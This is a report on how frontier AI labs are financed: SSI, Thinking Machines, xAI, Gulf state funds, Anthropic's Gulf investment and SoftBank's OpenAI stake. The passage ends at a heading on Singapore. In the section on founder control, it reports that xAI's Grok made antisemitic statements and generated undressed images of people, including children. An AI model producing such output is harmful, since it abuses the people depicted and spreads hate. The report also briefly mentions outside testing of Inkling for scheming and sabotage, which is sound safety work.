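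Published totals of SSI's funding differ. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion, including about $5 billion from Nvidia. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites the data firm PitchBook for $7 billion before Nvidia's investment. The rounds reported in the press add up to $3 billion before Nvidia's investment and $8 billion after it, so the Globes figure looks closer.

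Murati's lab has had a more public and more turbulent history. Its first round raised close to $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the smaller investors included the government of Albania, where Murati was born.

The terms were more unusual than the price. The Information reported that documents sent to prospective investors gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other four directors would have one each. The founding team would also get supervoting shares with 100 times the normal votes, so founders who together held just over 1% of the company's shares could outvote all the other shareholders. The report came out while the round was still open, and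 the final contracts are not public.

Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that after 25 years of investing he had only just come across such a board vote, but he saw the point of it. Each new funding round tends to add an investor to the board, until investors outnumber the founders and independent directors, and Murati's extra votes would prevent that.

Murati's control did not stop people leaving. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI hired two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz from the founding team. The two companies' leaders gave different accounts of Zoph's departure, and outsiders cannot tell which is fairer. Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, told OpenAI staff that he had informed Murati he was thinking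 of leaving before the dismissal, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines' staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. An unclear product plan had also frustrated some staff. Kahn and Goldman add that young labs may struggle to get enough chips. None of the reported reasons concerned safety.

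The departures probably cost the company money. It had sought a valuation of $50–60 billion, but that round failed, according to Forkast. By September it was in talks to raise $5–6 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, with Accel leading and Nvidia supplying about half (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). Those details came from a briefing Andreessen Horowitz gave its own investors. In November the company was still preparing the round and had lost a third of its team, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

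A price of $40 billion would still be more than three times the 2025 valuation, and the company now has concrete results. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company agreed to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips, as part of a deal in which Nvidia also invested. In July the company released Inkling, a model that anyone can download and modify. The company admits that Inkling is not the best model available, according to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026). It released a smaller successor in November.

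### How Musk paid for xAI

Unlike Sutskever and Murati, Elon Musk had a group of companies and investors he could draw on repeatedly. He founded xAI in March 2023. It raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, and $10 billion in June 2025, half of it debt, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round*. A $20 billion round in January 2026, part of it to be borrowed against chips, brought the total for these four rounds to $42 billion in about twenty months.

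Many of xAI's backers already knew Musk well. Valor Equity Partners, whose founder is a long-standing friend of his, had invested in Tesla and SpaceX. Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal had helped him buy Twitter in 2022, and all of them invested in xAI's first big round. An investor who has made money with a founder several times has good reason to back him again, but may hesitate to make demands that could get it shut out of his next company.

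Musk's companies then began to invest in one another. In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in a share swap that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt. Investors who had backed the Twitter purchase became shareholders in a fast-growing AI company. SpaceX reportedly put $2 billion into xAI later that year, and Tesla agreed to invest another $2 billion in January 2026. In February SpaceX bought xAI, again with shares, at valuations of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. Musk said the two belonged together because AI would eventually need data centres in space.

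SpaceX listed its shares later in 2026. The listing gave xAI's early backers shares they could eventually sell on the open market and gave the AI business access to much more money. It did not weaken Musk's control. In its investor brief *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI*, Open MIC objects that no one but Musk can dismiss him, because his shares carry ten votes each.

Critics had complained of conflicts of interest well before the merger. Tesla was developing AI too, and in June 2024 some of its shareholders sued Musk, arguing that he had started a competitor and diverted staff and resources to it. He had also let X and xAI have thousands of Nvidia chips originally meant for Tesla. Musk said Tesla had nowhere to install them at the time. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on an advisory proposal for the company to invest in xAI. More shares were for than against,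 but abstentions kept the proposal short of a majority, and Tesla invested anyway.

The SpaceX merger raised a similar problem, because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. At the agreed prices, xAI's shareholders received 20% of the combined company. If xAI had been worth half as much, a fair share would have been about 11%, and the difference would have come from SpaceX's other shareholders. Investors who owned similar stakes in both companies had little to lose from a mistaken price, but those who owned only SpaceX shares needed someone independent of Musk to bargain for them.

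### Does a founder's freedom protect safety work?

Some people hope that a founder whom every investor wants to back can protect safety work by refusing investors' demands. SSI shows that such founders can refuse. It raised about $3 billion and went two years without selling anything, which OpenAI could not have done given its expenses.

It is much harder to say whether SSI used that freedom for safety, because it has published so little. Its decision to scale up is consistent with the founders' original plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. But a lab with ten times the computing power has far larger bills and will probably need investors again sooner. Globes reported in August 2026 that some of SSI's backers were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product, though it named no source. It also reported that Gavin Baker, one of SSI's backers,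 expected the company's first language model within days. Sutskever's promise to wait for better safety methods will be much harder to keep once SSI has a model to sell.

Thinking Machines has published more that outsiders can assess. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested Inkling. Four outside organisations examined the model before release, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage, and FAR.AI, which checked whether the model would help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and other weapons. The company also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. It concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of open models already available.

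That is serious work for a young lab, but it did not require Murati to stand up to anyone. The company found no reason in the tests to hold Inkling back, so its investors had nothing to object to. The company has promised a more detailed framework, including conditions under which it would stop a release. Murati's voting power might matter if one of those conditions were met.

The opposite worry is that the same freedom removes a check on the founder. Nnamdi Okike of the venture firm 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that when a founder can win every board vote, the other directors in effect have no role in major decisions. Such a founder could overrule investors who want to rush a release, but also a director who wants to delay one. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Murati argued in June 2026 that the AI industry has too few structural checks.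 Her reported board vote fits poorly with that view.

The checks on Murati come from researchers and investors rather than her board. Researchers can leave, and new investors can offer a lower price or ask for ordinary voting terms, which Garfinkle expects at any company whose performance disappoints. Thinking Machines faced both kinds of pressure within a year. But these pressures arise from weak products, low pay or slow growth, so a careless founder who avoided those problems might never face them.

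The strongest evidence that founder control can be dangerous comes from xAI. It began as a benefit corporation, much like OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave up that status within about a year. Musk was also directly involved in how its chatbot, Grok, behaved. According to The Decoder, xAI repeatedly changed Grok's instructions to bring its answers closer to his views, and told it not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. Grok then made antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. From late 2025, its image editor let users undress people in photographs, and one user found that it would do this to children. By mid-February 2026, six of Musk's eleven co-founders had left xAI, for varied reasons.

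A conventional board might not have prevented any of this, since companies with ordinary boards also release harmful products. Musk's control also doesn't explain why investors kept investing, since they were free not to. In January 2026, while these images were spreading on X, they gave him more money than he had first sought.

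## Why do Gulf states fund AI labs, and what do they get in return?

MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), two of the investors who gave Musk more money than he first sought, are state-backed Gulf funds. A venture firm that invests in a lab mainly wants its stake to rise in value. Gulf funds want that too, but their governments also want American chips, data centres at home and good relations with Washington.

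### The funds and who controls them

A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's money. In the Gulf monarchies, members of the ruling family often chair these funds, so the person who chairs a lab's investor may also be a senior figure in a foreign government.

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has the two funds that matter most to AI labs, Mubadala and MGX. Mubadala is a general state fund of $385 billion. In 2024, it and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 founded MGX, which invests mainly in AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both MGX and G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*).

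QIA invests Qatar's income from natural gas. Saudi Arabia's main fund is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), whose chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, runs the country day to day. He also chairs Humain, a company PIF launched in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models. Kingdom Holding, a listed company, belongs mostly to Prince Alwaleed bin Talal rather than the state, but PIF has held about 17% since 2022.

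Gulf investors rarely reveal how much they put into a lab. Anthropic (2026) named MGX as a co-lead of its February round and QIA as one of 30 other significant investors, but gave no amount for either. Bloomberg noted that xAI did not break down its January round by investor. The few known amounts come from a bankruptcy sale and from the Saudi investors' own announcements.

| Investor | Lab | Date | Deal | Amount invested |
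|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion round | Undisclosed |
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2025 | $6.6 billion purchase of shares from staff | Undisclosed |
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | Co-led $122 billion round | Undisclosed |
| MGX and other UAE funds | OpenAI | November 2026 | First closing of the autumn round | Undisclosed; reportedly billions promised |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | Co-led $30 billion round | Undisclosed |
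| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion round | Undisclosed |
| MGX | xAI | December 2024 and January 2026 | $6 billion and $20 billion rounds | Undisclosed |
| Mubadala | Anthropic | March 2024 | Shares sold by the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX | About $500 million |
| QIA | Anthropic | September 2025 and February 2026 | $13 billion and $30 billion rounds | Undisclosed |
| QIA | xAI | December 2024 and January 2026 | $6 billion and $20 billion rounds | Undisclosed |
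| Kingdom Holding | xAI | May and December 2024 | Two $6 billion rounds | About $400 million in December |
| Humain (owned by PIF) | xAI | February 2026 | Late addition to the January round | $3 billion |

When SpaceX bought xAI, the xAI stakes became SpaceX shares. Humain's $3 billion was a little over 1% of xAI at the merger price, and about 0.25% of the combined company.

### MGX

MGX is the only Gulf investor known to have backed all three labs in 2026. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that MGX joined xAI's round in January, co-led Anthropic's in February and OpenAI's in March, and joined Anthropic's next round in May. Several firms co-led the February and March rounds, so co-leading them doesn't show that MGX set the terms. In the May round, MGX was a significant investor but not a co-lead, according to the announcement published by Singapore's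 state investor GIC (2026).

MGX invests partly with money from outside investors. On 1 July 2026 it announced that it had closed its first fund at $49 billion, above its $45 billion target. Dina reports that the money came from other sovereign funds in the region, pension funds around the world and large institutions. Abu Dhabi has traditionally invested its own oil wealth abroad, so raising outside money on this scale was new. MGX has not published how much each investor or region contributed.

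A lab that accepts money from MGX may therefore be taking it from a European pension fund or another Gulf state without knowing which. The outside investors probably make MGX behave more like an ordinary asset manager, because it owes them a return. But investors in such funds do not normally choose the investments, so Sheikh Tahnoon and his colleagues decide how to invest a sum that may be much larger than Abu Dhabi's own contribution.

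MGX had backed 14 companies by July. It described its purpose as giving investors access to "differentiated and restricted opportunities" in AI, according to Reddy. Shares in a private lab fit that description, since most pension funds could not have bought them directly on the same scale. MGX also owns infrastructure. It runs a $30 billion vehicle for data centres with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia, which Kuwait's sovereign fund has joined, according to BlackRock. MGX is also expanding an AI campus in France with the French lab Mistral.

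In the autumn MGX became more important to OpenAI. TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reported on 6 November that a group of UAE investors, including MGX, had promised billions of dollars to OpenAI's autumn round, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions. Investors then confirmed that MGX and SoftBank had joined the first closing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Even the $10 billion the Emirati funds had discussed in October would have bought less than 1% of OpenAI, but it would have supplied half of what the company was by then trying to raise.

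### What the Gulf states want

The investments have so far made money. Anthropic was worth $380 billion after the February round and about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. Allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold in between, a share bought in February roughly tripled in value in nine months. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, reported the gain while a UAE delegation was trying to build closer ties with American companies.

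Governments that depend on oil and gas revenue also need other income to replace it. Shares in AI labs are a hedge of sorts, because they would pay off if AI became a large part of the world economy, but they create few jobs in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. Data centres help the local economy a little more. They suit countries with cheap energy, land and capital, and a state can sell the computing power to its neighbours as well as use it.

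Data centres need advanced chips, however, and the best ones come from American companies that cannot ship them to the Gulf without a US government licence. This gives Gulf rulers another reason, besides their existing defence ties, to be useful to Washington. Buying shares in American labs helps in a general way, because it shows that they have sided with the US in its technology rivalry with China and gives important American companies a reason to want Washington to treat them well.

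It is hard to say how much each motive matters. MGX bought into OpenAI and xAI in late 2024, before the chip deals of 2025, so access to chips cannot be the whole explanation. But in autumn 2026 MGX reportedly combined an investment in OpenAI with an offer of computing capacity in the Gulf, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only returns.

### How chips, data centres and investment became linked

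The United States began requiring licences for advanced chip exports to the Gulf in 2023, mainly because it feared that China would obtain the chips or gain the use of them. G42 was a particular concern because it had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under security assurances that the US and UAE governments supported. At that stage, the Gulf side gave security promises in return for access, and the investment went from America to Abu Dhabi.

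In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including the Gulf states, could buy. Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington in March, and the UAE then promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In May, as President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, his administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

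The main bargain came during the tour, when the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. That equals all the Nvidia capacity OpenAI secured with its February 2026 funding. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In return, according to the White House's summary, the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. OpenAI, G42 and several American suppliers then announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt part of the campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

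The licences took longer. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had approved the first Nvidia sales under the agreement, worth several billion dollars, after the UAE made concrete plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. Those licences did not cover chips for G42 itself. In November, the department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The announcement came the same week the Saudi crown prince visited the White House and raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

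In November 2025, xAI and Humain announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI three months later as part of the same set of deals.

The evidence for these links varies a good deal:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Buyers of chips must meet security and reporting requirements | Stated by the Commerce Department |
| The UAE must match its data centres with equally large ones in the US | Stated by the White House |
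| The first licences waited for plans to match them dollar for dollar | Press reports citing unnamed sources |
| The Emirati investment gives OpenAI an option on Gulf computing capacity | Press reports on the autumn 2026 round |
| Buying shares in AI labs helped the UAE or Saudi Arabia to get licences | Inference from timing |

No published agreement counts shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI towards the promised investment, though the headline pledges are vague enough to include them. The White House's condition concerned data centres, so shares in these companies do not obviously meet it. MGX's infrastructure investments in the United States fit that condition better.

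Some critics suspect that investments benefiting the Trump family's business helped secure the chip licences. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump took office, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. The White House has denied any connection with the chip decisions, and no published evidence shows that the licences were granted in exchange for the deals. The deals still create an obvious conflict of interest, which makes the official explanation for the licences harder to accept without evidence.

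### How Anthropic came to accept Gulf money

In early 2024, FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic to repay its customers. Anthropic's founders were not running the sale but had the right to reject buyers. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. The largest buyer was a Mubadala subsidiary, which agreed to pay about $500 million. So Anthropic had a Gulf state among its shareholders, without having sought one, more than a year before its policy became controversial.

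On 20 July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*). He accepted that the investment would enrich "dictators" but thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success".

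WIRED published long extracts from the message, and his argument is more careful than that line suggests. He wrote that he had opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because authoritarian governments could use control of AI's supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies. Shares don't give them that control. He wanted only "narrowly scoped, purely financial" investment, which The American Bazaar also reports, and thought Anthropic should refuse if investors asked for more.

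Amodei also argued that it was consistent to want a rule against something and still do it once the rule had failed. Anthropic would have preferred that no lab take Gulf money or build there. Since its competitors were doing both, refusing alone would weaken Anthropic without keeping the money out of AI. This is a reasonable argument about collective action, and people accept it in other cases. Someone can support higher taxes, for example, without voluntarily paying more than they owe.

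Much of the press treated the message as a reversal. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) contrasted it with the company's past opposition to money from authoritarian regimes, and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted it with Anthropic's founding promise to develop AI ethically. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* noted that Amodei had earlier written that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world".

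The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair. Anthropic had rejected Saudi money on security grounds, and in the published extracts Amodei did not explain why Qatari or Emirati money was safer. But his statement about democracies was about who controls the technology, and a small shareholder without special rights has very little control over it.

A more serious problem is that the argument has no clear stopping point. If Anthropic may take money it dislikes because its rivals do, the same reasoning would let it build in the Gulf once enough rivals had built there. Amodei said he would refuse to do that, but his reason for refusing has to withstand the same competitive pressure that changed his mind about the money.

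On 2 September, six weeks after the message, QIA (2025) announced that it had joined Anthropic's $13 billion round, and Anthropic listed it as a significant investor. QIA invested again in February 2026, in a round co-led by MGX, another Gulf investor.

With hindsight, Anthropic may not have needed the Gulf funds, and Amodei's "substantially harder" looks like an overestimate. By October 2026 Anthropic had used up little of the money it had raised, and many other investors wanted shares. Given the long lists of other investors, Gulf funds probably didn't supply most of the money, so Anthropic could probably have gone without them and still had a large reserve. Amodei could not have known that in July 2025, when Anthropic was worth far less. A state fund's willingness to co-lead a round may also have reassured other investors.

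### Soft influence

Neither MGX nor QIA is known to have formal power to direct a lab, and their stakes are probably small. The more plausible risk is that a lab will find it harder to say no to them if it hopes they will invest more later. In the extracts that WIRED published, Amodei himself said that this prospect gives investors some soft power.

That risk depends on how badly the lab needs the money, so it is now greater at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Since its listing, Anthropic can sell shares to anyone with a brokerage account. OpenAI spent the autumn trying to persuade reluctant investors and was relying on UAE-based backers to anchor its funding round, according to *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI also has partners in the region who want its data centres built. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, runs the BlackRock infrastructure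 business that partners with MGX in the $30 billion vehicle. He does not represent MGX, but these deals involve a small group of people.

A Gulf investor would probably ask for computing capacity in its own country, or for help persuading Washington to license more chips. The investor has less obvious reason to care about how a lab tests its models. There is no public record of a Gulf fund pressing a lab to weaken a safety policy or asking for a stronger one. Such requests would normally be private, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that none were made.

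### Leaks of technology

Shares alone give an investor very little access to technology. A large shareholder may see accounts and forecasts, but it does not receive a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. The US government can also review foreign investments that come with board seats or access to sensitive technology, which gives a foreign fund a reason to stay passive.

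Data centres are a much bigger concern. Someone could divert their chips to China, a Chinese company could rent the chips remotely through an intermediary, or spies could steal the weights of a model running in them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that diversion was easy to detect, since the chips sit in two-ton racks that an inspector can count. He also thought refusing to sell the chips would push Gulf states towards Huawei.

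Counting racks would probably catch large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show who is using the chips or protect model weights. Licence conditions can deal with both problems if the operator checks its customers and the Commerce Department checks the operator. A data centre run by an American cloud company is easier to supervise than one run by G42 or Humain. Sacks's point about Huawei was fair, but it applies less to the very large campuses, because Huawei has struggled to make enough advanced chips even for China.

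Amodei's distinction between money and data centres is therefore well justified on security grounds. It is less useful for OpenAI and xAI, which have accepted both from the same countries.

### Aid to authoritarian governments

Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are monarchies that restrict political opposition and punish critics. Part of any profit on Anthropic shares goes to those governments, which can spend it on anything.

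The direct financial effect is probably small, however. If MGX had put a hypothetical $1 billion into Anthropic in February, it would have gained about $2 billion by the listing. That is 0.5% of Mubadala's assets alone, and some of the gain would belong to MGX's outside investors. Abu Dhabi could have made money on Nvidia shares instead, and now that Anthropic is listed, any state fund can buy its shares. A lab that refused Gulf money would mostly be declining to associate with these rulers, which has some value but takes little away from them.

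With enough computing power and AI systems, a state can read its citizens' messages at a scale that once required thousands of officials. Gulf states would like to have that capacity in their own territory, under their own law. A lab can forbid such uses in its terms of service, but it would be enforcing those terms against a government that hosts its data centre and may own some of its shares.

### Did war or a shortage of cash slow the money?

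The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at the Gulf states as well. Drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE. Qatar had to halt its production of liquefied natural gas, the main source of QIA's money.

Abu Dhabi kept investing after the war began. MGX co-led the OpenAI round that closed a month into the war and joined Anthropic's round in May. It closed its own fund above target by July and invested in OpenAI again in November. Some of those commitments probably dated from before the fighting, but MGX had several chances to withdraw and did not visibly take any.

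Qatar may have slowed its investment in AI labs. Anthropic named QIA as a significant investor in its September 2025 and February 2026 rounds, but not in its May round, the first after the war began. The May list was not exhaustive, so QIA may have invested a smaller amount, or it may simply have thought the $965 billion valuation was too high.

The New York Times reported in November 2025, before the war, that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had little cash left for new investments after spending heavily on projects at home, which PIF disputed. Saudi Arabia still invested $3 billion in xAI through Humain in February 2026, but no Saudi state fund is among the named investors in OpenAI's or Anthropic's 2026 rounds. In Anthropic's case, its earlier objection to Saudi investment may be a better explanation than a lack of Saudi cash.

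Because the funds do not disclose the size of their investments, outsiders cannot tell whether the total fell. OpenAI raised less than it wanted in the autumn, but the reported reasons were unrelated to the Gulf, and the Emirati group was then among its most willing investors. The war may matter more for the data centres, because a five-gigawatt campus would stay within range of Iranian drones if fighting resumed, while a fund could still sell its shares in a lab.

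## What role does Asian money play?

Gulf funds rarely disclose how much they invest in a lab, but SoftBank Group, a listed Japanese investment company, publishes its figures. By October 2026 it had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI, more than Amazon's $50 billion, and owned about 13% of the company. SoftBank borrowed much of that money, so its finances now depend on the price of OpenAI's shares. Singapore's two state investors have risked much less on American labs. China's labs raise most of their money at home.

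### How SoftBank paid for its stake

SoftBank's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, recently dismissed talk of an AI bubble as "blasphemy", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* (2026). SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) lists investments in OpenAI of $2.2 billion in the year to March 2025 and $32.4 billion in the following year. The company promised another $30 billion in February 2026, bringing the total to $64.6 billion.

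SoftBank calculates its 13% stake from a total that includes shares promised to OpenAI's staff and securities that can turn into shares. The total leaves out the warrants (rights to buy shares on set terms) held by OpenAI's non-profit foundation, so SoftBank's percentage would fall if the foundation used them.

SoftBank began by selling other investments, and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI. Between April and December 2025 it sold $21.3 billion of shares in T-Mobile, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia, according to AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings*. That included its whole Nvidia stake, which it sold for $5.83 billion in October, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).

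SoftBank also borrowed against the holdings it kept. Its most important holding besides OpenAI is the chip designer Arm, and CEO Insights Asia reports that SoftBank raised its margin loan on Arm shares from $13.5 billion to $20 billion and used all of it. A margin loan is secured by shares, and the borrower usually has to add cash or repay early if their price falls too far.

SoftBank needed money for its 2026 commitment to OpenAI faster than it could sell assets. In March, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Japan's three largest banks agreed to lend it up to $40 billion for a year without collateral, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). This is a bridge loan, which covers a payment until the borrower can arrange longer-term finance.

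| Date | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April–December 2025 | Sales of T-Mobile, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia shares | $21.3 billion |
| April–December 2025 | Borrowing against Arm and other holdings | $15.9 billion |
| March 2026 | One-year bridge loan | $40 billion available, $30 billion drawn |
| August 2026 | Loan tied to OpenAI's shares | $10 billion |
| September 2026 | Two-year loan from about 20 banks | $11.9 billion |
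| September 2026 | Foreign-currency bonds | Covered the last $10 billion payment to OpenAI |

These amounts don't add up to the cost of the stake, because SoftBank was also buying other companies and used some of the later borrowing to replace earlier loans. Within days of signing the two-year loan described in Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), SoftBank repaid the $25.9 billion it still owed on the bridge loan, six months early, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reports that the September bonds paid for the final instalment and that SoftBank then cancelled the facility.

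SoftBank therefore has more time to repay, but it must pay high interest. Some of its new bonds pay 9.75% a year, according to *孙正义的保险丝快断了* (袁, 2026), an article on SoftBank's credit. SoftBank's own interest bill reached ¥266 billion ($1.7 billion) in April–June 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. OpenAI loses money, so its shares are unlikely to bring in any cash until SoftBank sells some.

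The August loan was the hardest to arrange. Talks had stalled because OpenAI is private and lenders found it difficult to value, according to The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026). Singh (2026) explains in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that SoftBank did not formally pledge its OpenAI shares, but that a large fall in their value can oblige the borrower to put up more cash or repay. Most press accounts describe the stake as collateral, and the practical effect is similar, since SoftBank would have to find cash just after its largest AI investment had lost value.

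Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) reports that many of the same lenders had also financed part of the OpenAI stake that backs the new loan. A bank that made both loans has less protection than it would if they were unrelated, because both depend on OpenAI's value.

### What SoftBank gets besides shares

SoftBank and OpenAI launched a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, in November 2025. The venture sells companies in Japan a package called Crystal intelligence, which combines OpenAI's products with installation and support, according to SoftBank (2025). This gives OpenAI a sales force in a market where SoftBank already runs a large telecoms business, and it lets SoftBank earn money from OpenAI's technology before it can sell its OpenAI shares.

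The data centres involve much more money. OpenAI has signed long-term leases on SoftBank-backed sites in Texas and Ohio. Singh reports that SB Energy, part of the SoftBank group, is expected to build and run an eight-gigawatt complex in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The complex's capacity would exceed all the Nvidia capacity OpenAI secured in February.

SoftBank took $3.7 billion of charges in July–September 2026 after changing its plans for power equipment at its American data centres, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment. SoftBank is now both an investor in OpenAI and its landlord, and it needs OpenAI to grow quickly for both reasons.

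### How OpenAI's price affects SoftBank

SoftBank limits its debt with a loan-to-value ratio, its net debt divided by the value of what it owns. The ratio can rise without new borrowing. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) restates the company's aim to keep it below 25% in normal times and 35% in an emergency.

Suppose a holding company owns $300 billion of investments, including $100 billion in one startup, and owes $60 billion. Its ratio of debt to investments is 20%. If the startup loses half its value, the ratio rises only to 24%. But if the other investments are mostly AI companies too and fall by 40% at the same time, the total shrinks to $170 billion and the ratio reaches 35%.

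IFR reported in February 2026 that SoftBank's actual ratio had almost tripled in 18 months, to 20.6%. By the end of June it had fallen to 13%, partly because Arm's share price rose sharply. The rating agency S&P also counts margin loans, which SoftBank leaves out, so it put the March ratio at 33% when SoftBank's own figure was 17%. S&P's measure is the better guide to how a crash would affect SoftBank, because SoftBank would lose the shares behind those loans if it could not repay them.

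OpenAI also matters to SoftBank's profits. At the end of September SoftBank valued its stake at $99.6 billion, $45 billion more than it had paid up to then. That gain depends on the price of OpenAI's private funding rounds. SoftBank joined the autumn round, which valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, SoftBank's whole stake, including the October instalment, would be worth about $160 billion. SoftBank had an obvious interest in helping the round succeed, though it didn't set the price.

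Few of OpenAI's backers depend as much as SoftBank on when the company goes public. A listing would let SoftBank sell some of its OpenAI shares and give its lenders a public price for them. In late June 2026, reports that OpenAI might not list until 2027 cut SoftBank's market value by roughly $38 billion in one session, according to The Next Web (2026).

### What lenders and rating agencies say

Rating agencies disagree about SoftBank's credit. S&P rates it BB+, one step below investment grade, and raised its outlook from negative to stable in July, as 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026) reports. S&P cited Arm's share price, and its analyst Makiko Yoshimura called OpenAI's own credit "very weak". Motonishi and Muramatsu of the Japan Credit Rating Agency rated SoftBank much higher, at A, but with a negative outlook, and warned about the rising proportion of unlisted AI companies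 in its portfolio. Fitch named a fall in AI valuations as a major credit risk.

Bond investors became more nervous about SoftBank in the autumn. On 20 October, insuring its debt against default for five years cost 4.32% of the insured amount a year, the most since November 2022. Under the common assumption that creditors would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies a chance of default of roughly 7% a year. The true chance is probably lower, since insurers also charge for taking the risk.

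Some analysts think SoftBank's investments are too concentrated. David Gibson of MST Financial compared SoftBank to a roulette player who used to bet on many numbers and now bets only on red or black, according to 袁. Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors thinks OpenAI may be worth no more than $300 billion. At that valuation, SoftBank's 13% stake would be worth $39 billion, about $26 billion less than SoftBank paid.

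SoftBank's defenders also have a reasonable case. The company repaid the bridge loan early and keeps enough cash to cover two years of bond repayments. In August, 15 of 20 analysts rated its shares a buy or strong buy. SoftBank looks unlikely to default in the next year, but it could quite plausibly go through a period when it has to sell assets and can't fund OpenAI again.

### Singapore's state investors

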